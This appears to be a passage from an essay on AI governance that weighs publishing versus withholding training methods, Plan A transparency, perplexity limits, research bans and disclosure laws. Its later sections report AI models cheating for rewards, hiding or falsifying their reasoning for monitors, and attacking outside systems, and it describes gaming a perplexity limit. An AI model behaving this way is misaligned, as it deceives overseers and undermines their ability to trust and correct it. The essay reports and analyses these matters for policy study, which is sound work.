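They give the change a 2% chance of being a missing idea. Many groups study learning from few examples, so they expect someone else to find it in about a year. Even if it is a missing idea, there is a 50% chance that AGI would still be waiting for something else, such as more chips or another idea. There is also a 50% chance that nobody able to use the paper would do so. The expected time saved is

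0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 365 days ≈ 1.8 days

The team also gives a 10% chance that the change would make training 10% cheaper, which is worth about four weeks at present growth. If AGI is three years away, there is a 5% chance that others would not have found the change by then, so this adds 28 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.1 days. In total, publishing brings AGI about two days closer. Because the method is cheap enough for hundreds of groups to try, some of them careless, the team counts each of those days twice, which makes publishing equivalent to losing four days of safety work.

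On the benefit side, they estimate a 20% chance that the gain in interpretability survives in the largest models. If it does, they see a 50% chance that developers adopt the change early enough to matter. Safety researchers would then save 60 more days of work than if somebody else published the result later. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60, or six days.

The team could instead tell ten safety researchers. It expects only a third of the benefit of publishing, because most of the people who could use the method would not have it. If each of the ten has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, there is a 40% chance that the method leaks, and a leak would do as much harm as publishing. The table compares the options in days of safety work, first with a 2% chance that the change is a missing idea and then with a 10% chance.

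| Option | Benefit | Cost at 2% | Net at 2% | Cost at 10% | Net at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | 6 | 4 | +2 | 18.5 | −12.5 |
| Tell ten researchers | 2 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 7.4 | −5.4 |
| Keep it internal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 2%, the team should publish in full, including the code. Leaving out details would mainly hinder the safety researchers the team wants to help.

Now suppose the larger experiment had shown that the saving in examples grows with model size, much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. The team might give the change a 10% chance of being a missing idea. With every other guess unchanged, the expected harm from publishing would be three times the expected benefit, so the team should keep the method internal.

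The decision changes when the chance of a missing idea is just over 3%, and nobody can reliably tell 2% from 4%. A team whose estimate is near that threshold should look for evidence that would distinguish the two cases, starting with the larger experiment. It could also choose its confidants more carefully. If each of the ten had a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance of a leak would fall to about 10%. Telling them would then be slightly better than telling nobody, even if the chance of a missing idea were 10%.

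If the team keeps the method internal, it should watch for other groups that are getting close to it. Once another group publishes the same change, staying silent no longer delays anything, and the team can release its interpretability results the same day.

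## Setting rules for laboratories and governments

A rule that binds every team could delay a method for years or ensure that nobody has it alone, while a team that keeps a method to itself can delay it only until someone else finds it. Companies and governments can protect methods as secrets, open them to rivals and inspectors, or restrict the research. Each policy makes sense only under certain beliefs about how much is already known about building AGI and who knows it.

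### Guarding methods as secrets

AI companies already guard their models' weights. Copying two terabytes of weights through a connection limited to one megabyte a second takes over three weeks, which gives a security team time to notice. Methods are harder to guard because a researcher can explain a new training method in a short conversation.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that laboratories should protect their methods as well as their weights. He thought failing to do so was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. In the strictest version of this policy, researchers would live and work at a guarded data centre and could send nothing out. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, guesses that about 14% of progress in methods would leak even then. If researchers could come and go, and outsiders received censored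 reports, it guesses 47%.

Secrecy rests on the belief that a few laboratories hold valuable methods that others would take a long time to find. If the main methods are already public, secrecy protects only refinements. If rivals are close behind, it delays them by a few months, as it did with o1. If the last missing idea turns up in a university, security at the laboratories will not protect it.

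ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow so closely. Besides learning secret methods, these companies train on the answers of released American models, read blog posts and pick up ideas that spread from parties in San Francisco. Keeping American methods perfectly secret would therefore add less than seven months to the American lead.

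Secrecy also excludes people who might notice a danger. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, describe companies' internal and often private development of AI as a serious threat to society. Officials who can't share what they learn with outside experts have to rely on employees of the companies they regulate, who have a stake in what the officials conclude.

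In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes running METR's study of the risk that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta could lose control of their AI systems. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had said. When other experts finally saw the material, they raised points the group had missed.

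All four companies told METR that their models did not use designs that let them think in "neuralese", an internal code, instead of English. Four months after METR's report, unconfirmed news emerged that GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers, which could hide some of its reasoning. OpenAI may have adopted the technique later, or may not count it as neuralese. An inspector who could read the training code could check which designs the models use.

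### Opening research to everyone

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends almost the opposite policy. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. The two countries delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The authors don't expect this to happen.

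The central proposed policy is "total research transparency". Each government and the public could see almost anything that a company's own researchers can see, including training code, network designs and scaling curves. Anyone could pay to run the same experiments. Nobody, including the company's researchers, could look at the weights directly, and customers' data would stay private. Research would take place in special data centres that could send out only about a megabyte a second, and a public record would list everything that left.

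Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how each country could check that the other was complying. The two governments would control new chips through the few companies that design and make them. They would find existing chips by tracing sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The plan's authors think the governments would find 98.5% of all chips this way and could then move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. They calculate that a government secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

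The authors also expect openness to weaken the race, since a company has less reason to hurry towards a better method if its rivals will see it at once. Regulators could still ban some lines of research, but *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that American and Chinese regulators would ban only "egregiously dangerous" directions, and that the evidence behind each ban would be public.

Cotra thinks total transparency would make AI far easier to govern. Outside scientists could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about and check directly whether a company was following a rule. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful, because they have the expertise and a reason to report each other's violations. Transparency would also make it much harder for a company to train a hidden loyalty to itself into a model that a government relied on.

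Cotra doubts that the plan will happen, because the companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Semafor's *View: A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Cotra expects a more limited system in which independent auditors see what the public can't. METR already does this kind of work, and she wants its staff to be more deeply embedded in the companies. She warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI.

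Plan A assumes that, for many years, building dangerous AI will require a large number of chips. If so, a published method mostly helps organisations that inspectors are already watching. If AGI needs only one more idea and little computing power, total transparency would give everyone that idea, and no government could take it back. Alexander accepts that the deal would stop working once someone could train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware.

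The authors guess that about two-thirds of progress in methods would leak to secret projects under total transparency. Their main protection is for regulators to steer companies towards improving AI with more computing power, so that there are fewer new methods to leak. They also expect some advances, such as huge collections of training tasks, to spread slowly. Gundlach's finding that the transformer's advantage grew with scale supports them, since a small secret project would gain less from such an advance. But this is evidence about language models, and someone who expects a brain-like AGI has no reason to think it will follow the same pattern.

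### Publishing a measurement and agreeing on limits

Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, which show the company's progress but not its methods. Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki also called for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified safety goal. His example of a goal in the OpenAI essay is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

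Sam Altman supported the idea, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would begin. Companies would also need to agree on how to measure it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,300 has an average of about 0.62. Only the second would seem to have passed the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects new abilities. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, though not differences in what the models were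 trained on.

A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

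Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would go on finding better methods that the limit kept them from using in pretraining. The unused methods could leak, or a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues also think current base models may already be good enough for further training to produce an AI researcher better than any person. They still support Pachocki's proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare, but they would much prefer that it also limit progress in methods.

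The proposal assumes that dangerous abilities will come from better prediction of text. A new kind of AI that learned mainly by acting in the world might become dangerous without ever being given the test.

### Restricting the research itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose much stricter limits in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they want governments to stop its development worldwide. They would require international monitoring of anyone with more computing power than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques.

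MIRI's governance team turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility.

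The treaty restricts research because better methods would otherwise defeat a fixed limit on computing power. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third every year. After three years, a training run at the limit would match one that uses 27 times the limit today, which is more than outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The banned research would therefore include work that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also include work that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to train large models on scattered consumer machines.

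Inspectors could verify the limits on computing power much as they would under Plan A, by tracing chips and visiting data centres. Limits on research would be much harder to verify, because researchers can think anywhere and test some ideas on a laptop. The treaty would rely on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. A ban on publication is easier to enforce than a ban on research, because a paper has to reach readers to be useful. Some researchers would still share their work privately, but even an imperfect ban would slow the field, because researchers build on one another's results.

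A research ban is most useful if an idea is still missing or if better methods would let many more people build AGI. If the way to build AGI is already public, a ban comes too late, and only the limits on computing power could stop it from being built. If AGI is many decades away, or much less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a ban would sacrifice a great deal of useful science and medicine for little gain in safety. It would also be hard to decide fairly which research to ban, because safety work such as interpretability can help people design better models.

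Others would prepare for restrictions without imposing them yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to decide beforehand how much automation of AI research would be too dangerous. If companies passed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. Because Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, they recommend steps that would be worth taking anyway or cost little, including faster development of technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

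### Whether governments would be watching the right people

Steven Byrnes objects that most of these plans focus on the wrong researchers. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that people experimenting with small models and publishing the results determine how soon AGI arrives. He expects them to find a new method, after which tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks it would help only a little if governments knew where every large data centre was and what it was running. Regulating research on small models would matter more, but he calls that "a hell of an ask" and thinks it too unlikely to be worth discussing.

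Byrnes also worries that campaigns against LLMs may help the people he fears most, the researchers trying to replace LLMs. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too. They often describe their own work as making AI more controllable or robust, and Byrnes thinks most of them believe it. A regulator who accepted that description might encourage the search for a more dangerous kind of AI.

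Defenders of limits on large-scale computing can reply that present systems are the more immediate danger. LLMs have already broken into other companies' computers, while the method Byrnes expects has not appeared. A few companies own most of the necessary chips, and their data centres use so much electricity that governments can find them. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away. If LLMs would otherwise become catastrophically dangerous in 3 years, and a new method that needs little computing power would arrive in 15, strict limits on data centres would gain up to 12 years, even if they did nothing to delay the new method.

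The gain would be smaller if the limits changed what people worked on. Thousands of able researchers who could no longer train large models might look for methods that need less computing power, and find one sooner. Governments could reduce this risk by allowing safety research and practical uses of existing models to continue at large scale, so that researchers had other work to do. Limits on data centres are therefore a good defence against LLMs, but someone who shares Byrnes's view would also have to restrict publication or work out how to make brain-like AGI safe before anyone builds it.

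### What the law makes companies disclose

Most current legal duties concern what a company's models can do, how dangerous the company thinks they are, and what has gone wrong with them, rather than how the company trained them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessment. They may remove trade secrets from both. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, usually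 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure about methods, but mostly to regulators. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model's design, training methods and use of computing power, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The office must keep trade secrets confidential, and the public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the office.

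The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, adds no enforceable duties. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Donald Trump called it "morally binding". None of these laws or agreements requires a company to publish its training methods, so a company can keep them secret as long as it reports honestly on what its models do.

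### Keeping a model internal

A company can withhold a model but publish the method behind it, or the reverse. The two kinds of secrecy protect against different things, though people sometimes treat them as the same. A dispute at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 was about models.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies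 and sell outsiders only limited products for work such as science and mathematics.

The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't test models they can't access. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's point is sound, because a model can do harm without any customers, as unreleased models did when they attacked Hugging Face. A company can also use an internal model to speed up its own research, so withholding the model from others may increase the company's lead without slowing AI. Withholding a method from rivals makes it harder to copy, but doesn't stop the public from misusing a model that the company has already released.

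Keeping a model internal denies rivals one way of catching up, since they can't train on its answers. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change, or might even widen. But customers, independent testers and academic researchers would also wait longer.

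The law also regulates models less if they are never released to the public. Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a company puts a model on the market. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the state keeps these summaries confidential. A company that stopped releasing its best models would therefore have to tell the public less about them, even if they were more dangerous than the models it did release.

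Publishing measurements of internal models would fill part of that gap. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's perplexity figures include an internal model that predicts text much better than GPT-6.2, though outsiders don't know how often that model breaks rules or hides its reasoning.
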